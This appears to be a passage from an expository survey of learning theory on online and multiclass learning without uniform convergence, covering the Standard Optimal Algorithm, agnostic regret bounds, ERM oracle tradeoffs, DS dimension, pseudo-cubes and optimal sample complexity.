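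In the online game, a partial class is learnable if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, again in both the realizable and agnostic cases. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues left open whether every such class has an online learnable substitute. Cheung and colleagues (2023) answered no in *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes*, giving an online learnable partial class for which no substitute is even batch learnable. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes a bounded number of mistakes on this class. If it goes through any realizable sample repeatedly, it must therefore reach a predictor that fits the whole sample, so the predictors it can reach form a substitute. Since no substitute is batch learnable, this set of predictors has infinite VC dimension, and uniform convergence fails for it.

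## Online learners that need no uniform convergence

The online learners above each used a special feature of their class, such as a label that lists a set, a direction that identifies an operator, or digits that hold a code. The Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) uses only the Littlestone dimension $d_L$, which bounds the number of mistakes it makes on realizable data. With noisy labels, a weighted combination of many copies of the SOA achieves close to the best possible regret. Neither guarantee depends on the gap between average and expected losses.

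### Each mistake lowers the dimension

Let $V$ be the set of hypotheses in the class that fit every example so far. For a new point $x$ and a label $y$, let $V_{x,y}$ be the set of hypotheses in $V$ that give $x$ the label $y$. The SOA predicts the label $y$ for which $V_{x,y}$ has the largest Littlestone dimension, breaking ties arbitrarily.

The number of surviving hypotheses does not affect the SOA's prediction. Suppose a million of them label $x$ as 1, and each also labels exactly one other point as 1, a different point for each hypothesis. Eight more label $x$ as 0 and produce every labelling of three other points. A majority vote predicts 1. If the correct label is 0, the vote has made one mistake and may make three more. The SOA predicts 0, because the eight hypotheses have dimension 3 and the million have dimension 1. After that, it makes at most three more mistakes if the correct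 label is 0, and at most one more if it is 1.

The mistake bound holds because each mistake by the SOA lowers the dimension of $V$ by at least one. Suppose that $V$ has dimension $k$ and the SOA predicts $a$ when the correct label is $y \neq a$. If $V_{x,y}$ still had dimension $k$, then so would $V_{x,a}$, because $a$ is the label with the largest dimension. Each of the two sets would then shatter a tree of depth $k$. Joining these trees under a root $x$, with edges labelled $a$ and $y$, would give a tree of depth $k+1$ that $V$ shatters, which is impossible because $V$ has dimension $k$. So $V_{x,y}$ has dimension at most $k-1$.

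Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving set by at least 1. The dimension starts at $d_L$ and cannot fall below 0, because the true function always survives, so the SOA makes at most $d_L$ mistakes. No deterministic learner has a better guarantee, because an adversary that walks down a shattered tree can contradict each of the learner's first $d_L$ predictions. On the class of functions $h_A$, the SOA is the rule that predicts $*$ until a set appears.

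### Experts that update in a few chosen rounds

With noisy labels, one false label can remove the best hypothesis from the surviving set, and later labels may leave the set empty. Daniely and colleagues showed how to handle this when the number of possible labels is finite, but left open whether a finite Littlestone dimension is enough when there are infinitely many. Hanneke and colleagues proved that it is, with a learner that runs many copies of the SOA at once.

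Their learner has one expert for each set $J$ of at most $d_L$ rounds. This expert runs the SOA but updates only in the rounds in $J$, so in round $t$ its surviving hypotheses are those that fit the examples from earlier rounds in $J$. It ignores all other examples. The number of experts is

$$N=\sum_{k=0}^{d_L}\binom Tk\ \le\ \Big(\frac{eT}{d_L}\Big)^{d_L}.$$

For $d_L=1$ and 10,000 rounds there are 10,001 experts, one that never updates and one for each round.

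All experts start with equal weight. Each time an expert makes a mistake, the learner multiplies that expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. In the example with 10,001 experts, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 8 per cent. The learner predicts each label with probability proportional to the total weight of the experts that predict it. By the standard bound for this method, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best expert by at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, whatever the labels are.

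It remains to show that some expert does nearly as well as the best hypothesis $h$. Suppose we run the SOA but update it only in rounds where $h$ is right and the SOA is wrong. Let $J^*$ be the set of these rounds. Each update lowers the dimension by at least 1, and $h$ is never eliminated because it fits every example used in an update, so $J^*$ contains at most $d_L$ rounds. One of the experts therefore updates in exactly these rounds. Outside $J^*$, this expert is right whenever $h$ is right, because otherwise the run above would have updated. Its mistakes all fall in $J^*$ or in rounds where $h$ is wrong, so it makes at most $d_L$ more mistakes than $h$.

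The learner does not need to know which set is $J^*$, since its weights already protect it against every expert. Adding the two bounds gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ d_L+\sqrt{\frac T2\,d_L\ln\frac{eT}{d_L}} .$$

For $d_L=1$ and $T=10{,}000$ this is about 227, of which 1 comes from the expert's extra mistake and 226 from combining the experts. For $d_L=5$ and the same $T$ it is about 469.

The proof uses only the SOA's mistake bound, so any deterministic learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes on realizable data can replace the SOA, with $M$ in place of $d_L$. But the experts need the correct label in their update rounds, so the method does not work without changes under bandit feedback, where the learner learns only whether its prediction was right.

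### Copying a hypothesis exactly

The earlier method for two labels (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) also combines about $T^{d_L}$ experts, but those experts never look at the correct labels. Each expert has a list of at most $d_L$ rounds. It predicts the opposite of the SOA in those rounds and the same as the SOA in all others, and it trains its copy of the SOA on its own predictions. For any hypothesis $h$, one expert's list contains exactly the rounds where the SOA, trained on the labels of $h$, would disagree with $h$. That expert predicts the same label as $h$ in every round, even when $h$ is wrong, so its regret against $h$ is zero.

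This works because, with two labels, if one is wrong, the other is right. With $k$ labels, an expert also needs a label for each round on its list, as the scripts in the proof for finitely many labels do, so there are up to $k^{d_L}$ times as many experts. For $d_L=1$, 10,000 rounds and 50,000 labels, there are about 500 million experts, and the regret bound is 316. With infinitely many labels, no finite set of experts is enough. For the class of functions $h_A$, infinitely many labels are possible at the first point, and finitely many experts can predict only finitely many of them.

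The experts of Hanneke and colleagues instead take the label from the data and make one mistake for each update. The expert for $h$ is therefore right in all but $d_L$ of the rounds where $h$ is right. Its predictions are unconstrained where $h$ is wrong, so it may well be right in many of those rounds too. These extra correct predictions only help the learner, but they made it harder to find the exact order of the optimal regret.

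### Removing the logarithm

An adversary that tosses coins forces a regret of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$, which is about 40 for $d_L=1$ and 10,000 rounds, compared with the upper bound of 227. The two bounds differ in order of growth by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(eT/d_L)}$, and Hanneke and colleagues asked whether this factor is necessary. In October 2026, Ashkezari and Ben-David proved in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* that it is not, because the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$ for every class and every set of labels, finite or infinite.

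The logarithm appears because the bound counts every expert separately, even though many are almost as good as each other. If we tolerate 100 extra mistakes, an expert can find the best hypothesis late and still be good enough, so there should be many good experts. A short list of experts that update at fixed rounds, such as every hundredth, does not work, because the labels in those rounds may be false. For two labels, Alon and colleagues could not determine whether short lists of approximate experts always exist. They instead used a fractional cover, which is a probability distribution over experts such that, for every hypothesis and every sequence, a randomly drawn expert is a good approximation with at least a certain probability.

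Ashkezari and Ben-David adapted this idea to experts that match a hypothesis in only one direction. They define the deficit of an expert relative to $h$ as the number of rounds where $h$ is right and the expert is wrong. A one-sided fractional cover guarantees enough probability to experts with a small deficit. When $d_L=1$, a simple construction gives weight 1 to the expert that never updates and weight $1/m$ to each expert that updates once, where $m$ is a chosen tolerance. The total weight is $1+T/m$. Take any $h$ and list the rounds where $h$ is right and the expert that never updates is wrong.

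- If there are fewer than $m$ such rounds, the expert that never updates has a deficit below $m$. Its weight is 1.
- If there are at least $m$, consider the $m$ experts that update in the first $m$ of these rounds. The one that updates in the $r$-th has a deficit of exactly $r$, because after its update only $h$ survives. Their total weight is $m\cdot\frac1m=1$.

Either way, the experts with a deficit of at most $m$ have at least $1/(1+T/m)$ of the total weight. With $T=10{,}000$, this bound is $1/10{,}001$ for $m=1$ and $1/101$ for $m=100$. For larger $d_L$, repeating the argument after each update shows that, for any $s$ between $d_L$ and $T$, some distribution gives a probability of at least $(s/2eT)^{d_L}$ to the experts with a deficit of at most $s$.

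### A game against finitely many experts

These distributions serve only in the analysis. To find the learner's own weights, Ashkezari and Ben-David consider a game in which the learner may play only mixtures of the experts. Since there are finitely many experts, the minimax argument of Rakhlin and colleagues applies without any assumption on the class, and the adversary can again announce the probabilities of the next label first. The learner's best reply is to follow the expert that is most likely to be right. Let $b_t$ be that expert's probability of being right. The best possible regret in this game is

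$$\sup_{\text{adversaries}}\ \mathbb E\,\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\big(\mathbf 1[h(x_t)=Y_t]-b_t\big),$$

where $Y_t$ is the random label.

Unlike this formula, the bound through sequential uniform convergence compares each $h$ with its own expected success. On the class of functions $h_A$, suppose the adversary draws 10,000 points at random from a million and labels them all $*$. After the game, let $A$ be the set of points that did not appear. Then $h_A$ was right in all 10,000 rounds, although its chance of being right on a random point is only about 1 per cent. Its success exceeds its expected success by about 9,900, nearly the largest gap possible. In the new formula, $b_t=1$ in every round, because the expert that never updates predicts $*$. Every term is therefore at most 0, and $h_A$ contributes nothing.

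This is why bounding the complexity of the loss class could not give the optimal regret. For the functions $h_A$ the bound is vacuous, although the true regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Such a bound was enough in Alon and colleagues' proof for two labels because there the loss class has the same Littlestone dimension as the hypothesis class.

### Adding up approximations at many scales

The last step shows that the value of the game is of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$. For a single expert, whose chance of being right never exceeds $b_t$, the sum in the formula is at most a random fluctuation of order $\sqrt T$. Chaining extends this to all hypotheses at once by approximating each hypothesis $h$ with a sequence of experts. Their deficits are at most $T$, $T/4$, $T/16$ and so on, until this tolerance is below $4d_L$. For $d_L=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the sequence has seven experts. The sum for $h$ is then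 at most the fluctuation of the first expert, plus the differences between successive experts, plus the last tolerance.

If two successive experts differ in only about $s$ rounds, their difference fluctuates by order $\sqrt{s\,d_L\ln(eT/s)}$. The logarithm comes from the small probability that the cover gives to good experts at tolerance $s$. It grows as $s$ shrinks, but the product $s\ln(eT/s)$ still shrinks. Each step to a finer tolerance contributes roughly half as much as the previous one, so the sum is of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$ however many steps there are.

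Two experts with small deficits can still differ, because one of them might be right in thousands of rounds where $h$ and the other expert are wrong. Ashkezari and Ben-David exclude this using the benchmark $b_t$. A hypothesis whose total score is below the sum of the $b_t$ cannot cause any regret, so we can assume that $h$ reaches the benchmark. An expert with many more correct predictions than $h$ would then have to exceed the benchmark by a wide margin, which it can do only by luck. The number of its extra correct predictions is therefore at most its deficit plus a random fluctuation of order $\sqrt{d_LT}$, up to a logarithm. The fluctuation adds only lower-order terms to the final sum.

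The result also covers two labels, so the sharp bound of Alon and colleagues holds without their minimax assumption.

The new bound improves the order of growth, but the constant in its proof is at least 56. For $d_L=1$, the older bound, which includes a logarithm, is therefore smaller until the number of rounds has about 2,700 digits. The proof also constructs the learner's weights by working backwards from the end of the game through every possible continuation, which is impractical.

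OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model produced the proof. Ashkezari and Ben-David had introduced one-sided covers in an unpublished project, and they asked the model to develop a fractional version and use it to remove the logarithm. They then checked and rewrote the result.

### The cost of computing the dimension

The regret bounds ignore computing time, and the SOA can be very slow. In each round it has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of the sets $V_{x,y}$. If the class is finite and the learner has a table of size $n$ with each function's label at each point, a straightforward algorithm computes the dimension in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, as Manurangsi (2022) notes in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*. For a table with a million entries, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{120}$. Manurangsi shows that, under standard but unproven assumptions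 about computational hardness, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a factor that grows more slowly than $\log n$. An algorithm that always answers 1 achieves a factor of order $\log n$.

For infinite classes the SOA may not be computable. *On Computable Online Learning* (Hasrati and Ben-David, 2023) constructs a class of computable functions with finite Littlestone dimension for which no program achieves the optimal mistake bound. Under a weaker requirement on how a program can list the class, it gives a class of finite dimension on which every computable learner can be forced to make any number of mistakes. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (2024) proposes a dimension for computable learners, which requires a program that can find, in every tree too deep for the class, a path that no member fits. If a class has a learner that always halts and makes at most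 $d$ mistakes, its effective dimension is at most $d$. The paper proves the converse for $d=1$.

These results concern arbitrary classes, but the Littlestone dimension of a class with a simple structure may have a simple formula. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) computes the exact dimension of intervals and their unions, and gives an explicit learner that achieves it. Thresholds on a known list of $N$ points have dimension $\lfloor\log_2(N+1)\rfloor$, and the learner can use binary search instead of the SOA.

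### Learners that can only query the class

An alternative to the SOA is to give the learner the tool that works in batch learning. The learner does not know the class but can call an ERM procedure, which takes labelled examples and returns a member of the class that fits them. According to *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, the learner in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2023) makes at most order $256^{d_L}$ mistakes on two-label classes. If the learner may query only examples it has already seen, an adversary can force any such learner to make at least order $3^{d_L}$ mistakes.

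*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) proved that some classes force any learner that relies on ERM calls to make order $2^{d_L}$ mistakes, even if it may submit any examples, any finite number of times. With noisy labels, some classes force a regret of order $\sqrt{T2^{d_L}}$. For $d_L=5$, the SOA makes at most 5 mistakes, the lower bound is of order 32, and $256^5$ is about a trillion. An ERM call returns one function that fits the data, but the SOA uses the Littlestone dimension of the whole set of functions that fit. The same paper constructs partial classes of Littlestone dimension 1 on which every learner that relies on ERM calls makes a number of mistakes proportional to $T$.

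With noisy labels, the number of calls is a second problem. The two-label method needs an expert for every list of possible mistakes, so if the underlying learner may make $2^{O(d_L)}$ mistakes, the number of calls is of order $T^{2^{O(d_L)}}$. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) reduces this to order $T^{d_{VC}+1}$, where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension. It also replaces the ERM procedure with a weaker one that answers only whether some member of the class fits the given examples.

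Their learner keeps a list of label sequences instead of a list of experts. In each round it extends every sequence with a 0 and with a 1, queries the procedure about both, and discards the sequences that no member of the class could have produced. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, at most order $t^{d_{VC}}$ sequences remain at round $t$. Each remaining sequence receives the combined weight of all the experts that would have produced it, so the regret bound does not change. The new method needs much less memory, even for a learner that can run the SOA. For a class with $d_L=5$ and $d_{VC}=1$, the old method tracks about $8\times10^{17}$ experts over 10,000 rounds, and the new one tracks at most 10,000 sequences.

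This does not extend directly to infinitely many labels, because the list of sequences a class can produce may be infinite after one round, as it is for the functions $h_A$. The subsequence experts avoid the list but need a learner for realizable data.

A learner that makes very few calls has higher regret. Attias and colleagues consider classes in which each member gives the label 1 to one block of points, and the learner does not know where the blocks are. After every call, the adversary moves to blocks that the call did not reveal. With 9 calls and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 495, although the Littlestone dimension is only 1. In general, $Q$ calls force regret of order $T/Q$ as long as $Q$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$. A learner can still save calls by running on a random subset of the rounds. The proof uses the adversarial law of large numbers, so for two labels uniform convergence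 is still useful for saving computation. It is open how many calls are needed for regret of order $\sqrt T$, since the lower bound is only about $\sqrt T$ and the upper bound is $T^{d_{VC}+1}$.

A learner that knows all $T$ points in advance, with only the labels hidden, can avoid the exponential number of mistakes. It can use order $T^{d_{VC}+1}$ yes-or-no calls to list every labelling that the class can produce on those points, and then play as though it knew the class. Far fewer calls may be enough for special classes, but the outcome can depend on which fitting function the ERM procedure returns. *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) studies thresholds on a million points whose order the learner does not know. If the procedure always returns the fitting threshold with the fewest 1s, the mistakes and calls of any deterministic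 learner can add up to at least 999,999, while a randomised learner makes only order $\log T$ of each. If the procedure instead returns the middle fitting threshold, a deterministic learner makes at most 20 calls and 20 mistakes.

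## Batch multiclass learners that need no uniform convergence

With many labels, ERM can fail even on random data. For the functions $h_A$, Daniely and colleagues found one ERM rule that learns quickly and another that never learns. Some learnable classes cannot be learned by any rule that picks a member of the class. The learners that replace ERM never control the gap between average loss on the sample and expected loss over the whole class.

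### A class that no proper learner can learn

In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) take $d$ points and keep only the functions $h_A$ whose set $A$ contains exactly half of them. Let $d=200$, choose $A$ at random among the sets of 100 points, and draw the examples uniformly from the 100 points outside $A$, so every label is $*$. After 20 examples, the learner has seen at most 20 distinct points, and each unseen point is in $A$ with probability at most $100/180$. A proper learner must output some $h_B$ with 100 points in $B$, and $h_B$ errs on every point of $B$ outside $A$. Its expected error is therefore at least 44 per cent.

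The constant predictor $*$, which is $h_\varnothing$, makes no errors here, but the class does not contain it. The good ERM rule for the full class of functions $h_A$ may output $h_\varnothing$, so it is an improper learner here. It still needs only $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples whatever $d$ is, while every proper learner needs order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. With infinitely many points, a similar class is learnable, but not by any proper learner. Researchers had mostly used improper learning to save computing time, so Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz were surprised that a learner with unlimited computing power can also need it.

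Smaller gaps appear in classes used in practice. A linear multiclass predictor has a weight vector $w$ with $d$ coordinates and gives $x$ the label $y$ that maximises $\langle w,\Psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\Psi$ is a fixed function that maps a point and a label to a vector. With $k$ labels, some ERM rule for such a class can need order $d\ln k/\varepsilon$ examples, while another learner needs order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ for any number of labels. The gap is only logarithmic in $k$, so every ERM rule still learns these classes when $k$ is finite.

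### Predicting the label of one point at a time

One learner that works for every learnable class waits until it sees the test point before choosing a function. Given $n$ labelled examples and a test point $x$, it lists all the patterns of labels that the class can produce on these $n+1$ points. It keeps the patterns that match the known labels, which can differ only at $x$. If more than one remains, the learner has to pick one.

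The learner makes these picks in advance for every group that could arise, treating each of the $n+1$ points in turn as the one with the hidden label. Suppose its picks are such that every pattern loses in at most $M$ of the groups it belongs to. Since the examples and the test point are independent draws from one distribution, the test point is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ points. The expected error is therefore at most

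$$\frac{M}{n+1}.$$

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the one-inclusion graph algorithm for two labels, and Rubinstein and colleagues extended it to many. The proof of its error bound uses only the symmetry between the training examples and the test point.

For the functions $h_A$, if any visible label is a set, the group contains only one pattern. If all the visible labels are $*$, the group contains the all-$*$ pattern and the patterns with a set at the hidden point. The learner then predicts $*$, so it errs once on a pattern with exactly one set label, when that label is hidden, and never on any other pattern. So $M=1$, and the expected error after 50 examples is at most $1/51$.

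Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the best choice of picks has an error within a factor of 2 of the smallest that any learner can guarantee in this leave-one-out test. This settles how to learn in principle, although listing all the patterns is usually far too slow. The best $M$ can depend on $n$, so a second question is whether a single number bounds it. Such a number would play the role of the VC dimension.

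### Pseudo-cubes

Picking is hard if every pattern has a rival at every point. A pseudo-cube is a finite, non-empty set of patterns with this property, so for each pattern and each point, some other pattern in the set differs from it at that point only. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube on $d$ points is the set of all $2^d$ labellings. With more labels there are others, such as these six patterns on two points, which Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) give in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets*:

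$$(1,2),\ (3,2),\ (3,4),\ (5,4),\ (5,6),\ (1,6).$$

The six patterns form a ring in which neighbors differ at exactly one point. A learner that sees the label 3 at the first point cannot tell whether the second label is 2 or 4. The Natarajan dimension of the set is still 1, because no two labels at the first point occur in all four combinations with two labels at the second.

The DS dimension of a class, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, is the largest number of points on which its patterns include a pseudo-cube. It is at least the Natarajan dimension and at most the graph dimension. For the functions $h_A$ it is 1, because a set label at one of two points determines the label at the other, while a pseudo-cube would also need a pattern with the same label at the first point and a different label at the second.

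If an adversary draws the target at random from a pseudo-cube, a learner that knows the labels of all points but one still errs on the last with probability at least one half. This extends the coin-toss argument from two labels to many and shows that every learner needs on the order of $\mathrm{DS}/\varepsilon$ examples. A pseudo-cube accounts for everything that the visible labels reveal, whereas the graph dimension tracks only whether each label is right or wrong.

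Pseudo-cubes on many points can have Natarajan dimension 1, but they are hard to find. For three points, the smallest that Brukhim and colleagues know of has 54 patterns. It can be drawn as a surface made of 54 triangles. Each triangle is a pattern, each corner is a label at one of the three points, and triangles that share a side are patterns that differ at only one point. For four points, they found one with 118,098 patterns and checked it by computer. For larger numbers of points, they rely on a construction from topology by Januszkiewicz and Świątkowski. Joining these sets of patterns for all numbers of points gives their unlearnable class of Natarajan dimension 1.

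### A short list first, then one label

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that a learnable class must have finite DS dimension. Brukhim and colleagues later proved the converse by building a learner for every class with finite DS dimension.

The construction starts from a very weak learner. Let $d$ be the DS dimension. The patterns on any $d+1$ points contain no pseudo-cube, so some pattern is determined by its labels at $d$ of the points, and the learner can predict its label at the remaining point correctly. Removing this pattern and repeating the argument on the rest gives predictions that are correct for at least one point of every pattern. After training on $d$ examples, the learner therefore has expected error at most $d/(d+1)$. For $d=9$ that is 90 per cent, far too high for standard boosting, which needs an error below one half.

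Brukhim and colleagues first predict a list of labels, or menu, instead of a single label. Their learner takes $d+t$ examples, runs the weak learner on every subset of size $d$, and collects the predictions into the list. The list contains the correct label with probability at least $(t+1)/(d+t+1)$. With $d=9$ and $t=3$, twelve examples give a list of at most 220 labels that contains the correct one with probability at least $4/13$, or about 31 per cent.

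The learner can now cover a whole training sample. It finds twelve examples whose lists contain the correct label for at least 31 per cent of the sample, removes the examples those lists cover, and repeats on the rest. For a sample of 1,000, 35 rounds are enough, and merging the lists leaves at most 7,700 candidate labels for each point, even if the original label set is infinite.

Choosing among 7,700 candidate labels cannot in general be reduced to ordinary learning with finitely many labels by discarding the functions that leave the list, because none may remain. Suppose the class consists of the functions on an infinite domain that give the label 0 to all but finitely many points and 1 or 2 to the rest. If the list is $\{1,2\}$ everywhere, no function in the class stays inside it on infinitely many points, although for every finite sample some function stays inside it on the whole sample.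 The one-inclusion graph algorithm avoids the problem because it uses only the label patterns that the class produces on the sample and the test point. With lists of at most $p$ labels and Natarajan dimension $d_N$, its expected error after $n$ examples is at most $20\,d_N\log_2(p)/n$.

With longer lists, the first step needs fewer examples, of order $d^2/t$, and the second needs more, of order $d\,t$ if $d_N$ is as large as $d$. For $d=100$ the total is smallest at $t=10$, where each step needs about 1,000 examples, up to constants and logarithms. In general the best choice is $t=\sqrt d$, which gives order $d^{1.5}/\varepsilon$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$. The lower bound is of order $d/\varepsilon$.

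### Sample compression and noisy labels

The algorithm of Brukhim and colleagues is a sample compression scheme, an idea that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. One part of such a scheme selects a few examples from any sample that a member of the class fits, and the other turns those examples into a predictor that must label the whole sample correctly.

Linear multiclass predictors have a simple compression scheme, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use for the fast learner mentioned above. The scheme forms the vector $\Psi(x_i,y_i)-\Psi(x_i,y)$ for each example $(x_i,y_i)$ and each wrong label $y$, and takes $w$ to be the shortest vector in the convex hull of these vectors. This $w$ has a positive inner product with each of them, so it labels every example correctly. It is also a convex combination of at most $d$ of them, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so the scheme keeps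 only the examples they come from. Recomputing the shortest vector from these examples gives $w$ again.

The compression bound from robust learning applies here too. If a compression scheme keeps $k$ of $m$ examples, its error is at most of order $(k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta))/m$, regardless of the number of labels.

*On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) proves that learning and compression are equivalent in multiclass prediction. To turn a learner into a compression scheme, suppose the learner reaches error one third with $d_0$ examples. Then for any weighting of a sample of $m$ examples, some $d_0$ of them give a predictor that errs on at most about a third of the weight. By the minimax theorem, there is a distribution over choices of $d_0$ examples such that the resulting predictor is right on each example in the sample with probability about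 two thirds. Some majority vote over order $\ln m$ such choices is right on the whole sample. The scheme keeps order $d_0\ln m$ examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

The same scheme also works with noise. If the best member of the class errs on 120 of 1,000 examples, the learner can apply the scheme to the other 880, which that member fits. The resulting predictor is right on all 880, so it makes no more errors on the 1,000 than the best member does. Since it depends on few examples, its true error is close to its average error on the 1,000. So a multiclass problem that is learnable without noise is also learnable with noise. For two labels this follows from uniform convergence, but that proof does not work for infinitely many labels.

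The argument relies on the zero-one loss, under which the best member already has the maximum loss on each of the 120 examples it gets wrong. If the loss for a mistake could be either $1/2$ or 1, the new predictor might have loss 1 where the best member had loss $1/2$. David and colleagues construct a problem with only three loss values that is learnable without noise but not with it. The same is true of the real-valued functions $f_A$, because noise destroys their code.

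Learnability and uniform convergence also differ in the compression they guarantee. David and colleagues prove that every multiclass problem with uniform convergence has a compression scheme whose size does not grow with the sample. Learnability alone guarantees only a scheme of size order $\ln m$ for a sample of $m$ examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) shows that, for every DS dimension, some classes have no scheme smaller than order $\mathrm{DS}\cdot\ln m$, so uniform convergence fails for these classes.

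### Two dimensions for noisy data

The reduction from noisy to noiseless learning is expensive. It gives order $\mathrm{DS}^{1.5}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and for a long time the DS dimension seemed to be the only quantity that mattered. In November 2025, *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* showed that order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Nat}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\mathrm{DS}^{1.5}}{\varepsilon}$$

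examples are enough, up to logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$, where Nat is the Natarajan dimension. For small $\varepsilon$ the first term dominates, so the Natarajan dimension, which cannot decide whether a class is learnable, decides how many examples a high accuracy takes.

The learner again finds a list and then chooses within it, but with noisy labels a list with low error is not enough. For example, suppose the predictors are the constants 0 to 1,000, and the correct label is 0 with probability $1/3$ and otherwise uniform over 1 to 1,000. The best constant is 0, with error $2/3$. The list of labels 1 to 1,000 has error $1/3$, but only because it is long. It omits 0, and any predictor that answers from it is right with probability $2/3{,}000$, or about 0.07 per cent.

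The learner therefore needs a list that contains a member's prediction nearly every time that prediction is correct. The learner works in three stages and uses fresh examples in each.

1. **A finite substitute for the class.** The learner takes a compression scheme and reconstructs a predictor from every small subset of its first sample. For any member $h$, one of these subsets comes from compressing the examples on which $h$ is right. The result is a finite set $\mathcal F$ that contains, for every $h$, a predictor that is almost always right where $h$ is right. This predictor never fails to match a correct answer of $h$ on the sample, so the stage needs order $1/\varepsilon$ examples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.
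2. **A list.** The learner runs multiplicative weights on $\mathcal F$, drawing one predictor per example and adding it to the list. A predictor in $\mathcal F$ earns a reward of 1 if it is right on the new example and nothing already on the list is.
3. **A choice from the list.** The learner competes with the best member of the class but counts that member's answers outside the list as errors.

The second stage uses a regret bound in an unusual way. On any fresh example, only the first predictor on the list to be right could have earned the reward, so the predictors drawn earn at most 1 in total, in expectation. By the regret bound, no predictor in $\mathcal F$ can earn much more than they do, and its expected total over $T$ rounds is at most $2+4\ln|\mathcal F|$. Expected rewards never rise as the list grows. In the last round, the probability that a given predictor is right while the list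 misses the label is therefore at most

$$\frac{2+4\ln|\mathcal F|}{T}.$$

About 5,700 examples are enough for a million predictors and a probability of $\varepsilon = 1$ per cent. Uniform convergence over all possible lists can require order $\ln|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which includes an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 in this case.

In the last stage each point has at most $T$ candidate labels, so the classical dimension bounds for a finite label set apply again, and the stage needs order $\mathrm{Nat}/\varepsilon^2$ examples up to logarithms. Limiting the candidate labels does not restore uniform convergence. Take the functions $h_A$ and a list that contains only $*$. On examples labelled $*$, these functions still produce every pattern of right and wrong answers, because they can answer outside the list. The learner must answer from the list, so it is always right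 on such examples. The proof treats answers outside the list as undefined and then uses the one-inclusion graph algorithm and compression, as for the partial classes with two labels.

### How the gap closed in 2026

The exponent 1.5 in the 2025 bound comes from noiseless learning, where the gap between $\mathrm{DS}$ and $\mathrm{DS}^{1.5}$ remained. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had conjectured in 2014 that the best $M$ in the one-inclusion graph algorithm is at most a constant times the DS dimension, for every sample size. In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues still listed the gap as a central open question. Their paper contained the missing step, which Pabbaraju used to prove the conjecture the same month.

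If the $k$ labels are written as numbers, a pattern on $n$ points is a list $(w_1,\dots,w_n)$. Let $W$ be a finite set of patterns with DS dimension $d$. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every function from $W$ to the real numbers is a linear combination of products such as $w_1^2w_5$, each involving at most $d$ of the $n$ points. Counting these products shows that $W$ has at most $\sum_{i\le d}\binom ni(k-1)^i$ patterns, which is a version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma for $k$ labels.

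Pabbaraju counts them differently. Choose $|W|$ of the products that form a basis. A product that does not involve point $i$ has the same value on all patterns that differ only at $i$. There are $N_i$ groups of such patterns, so at most $N_i$ products in the basis leave out $i$, and at least $|W|-N_i$ involve it. Each product involves at most $d$ points, so adding up over the points gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|W|-N_i\big)\ \le\ d\,|W| .$$

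The left-hand side is the total number of losses that the learner's picks cause, because a group of $g$ patterns has one winner and $g-1$ losers. Each pattern therefore loses at most $d$ times on average. Because the bound also holds for every subset of $W$, the learner can arrange its picks so that no pattern loses more than $d$ times. In the ring of six patterns, each point has three groups of two, so the left-hand side is 6 and the right-hand side is 12.

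With $M\le\mathrm{DS}$, the algorithm has an expected error of at most $\mathrm{DS}/(n+1)$. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Pabbaraju takes a majority vote over copies of the algorithm trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample, which needs at most

$$9.64\,\frac{\mathrm{DS}+\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. For a DS dimension of 10, that is fewer than 3,000 examples for an error of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The lower bound has the same order, so the number of examples that noiseless multiclass learning needs is now known up to a constant factor.

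With noise, the optimal number of examples is of order $\mathrm{Nat}/\varepsilon^2+\mathrm{DS}/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and DS dimension 100 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound of Brukhim and colleagues gives 10 million examples, the 2025 bound gives 110,000 and the new one gives 20,000. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) attributes the two terms to the learner's two steps. The DS dimension controls whether the list contains the correct label, and the Natarajan dimension controls the choice among the labels on it.

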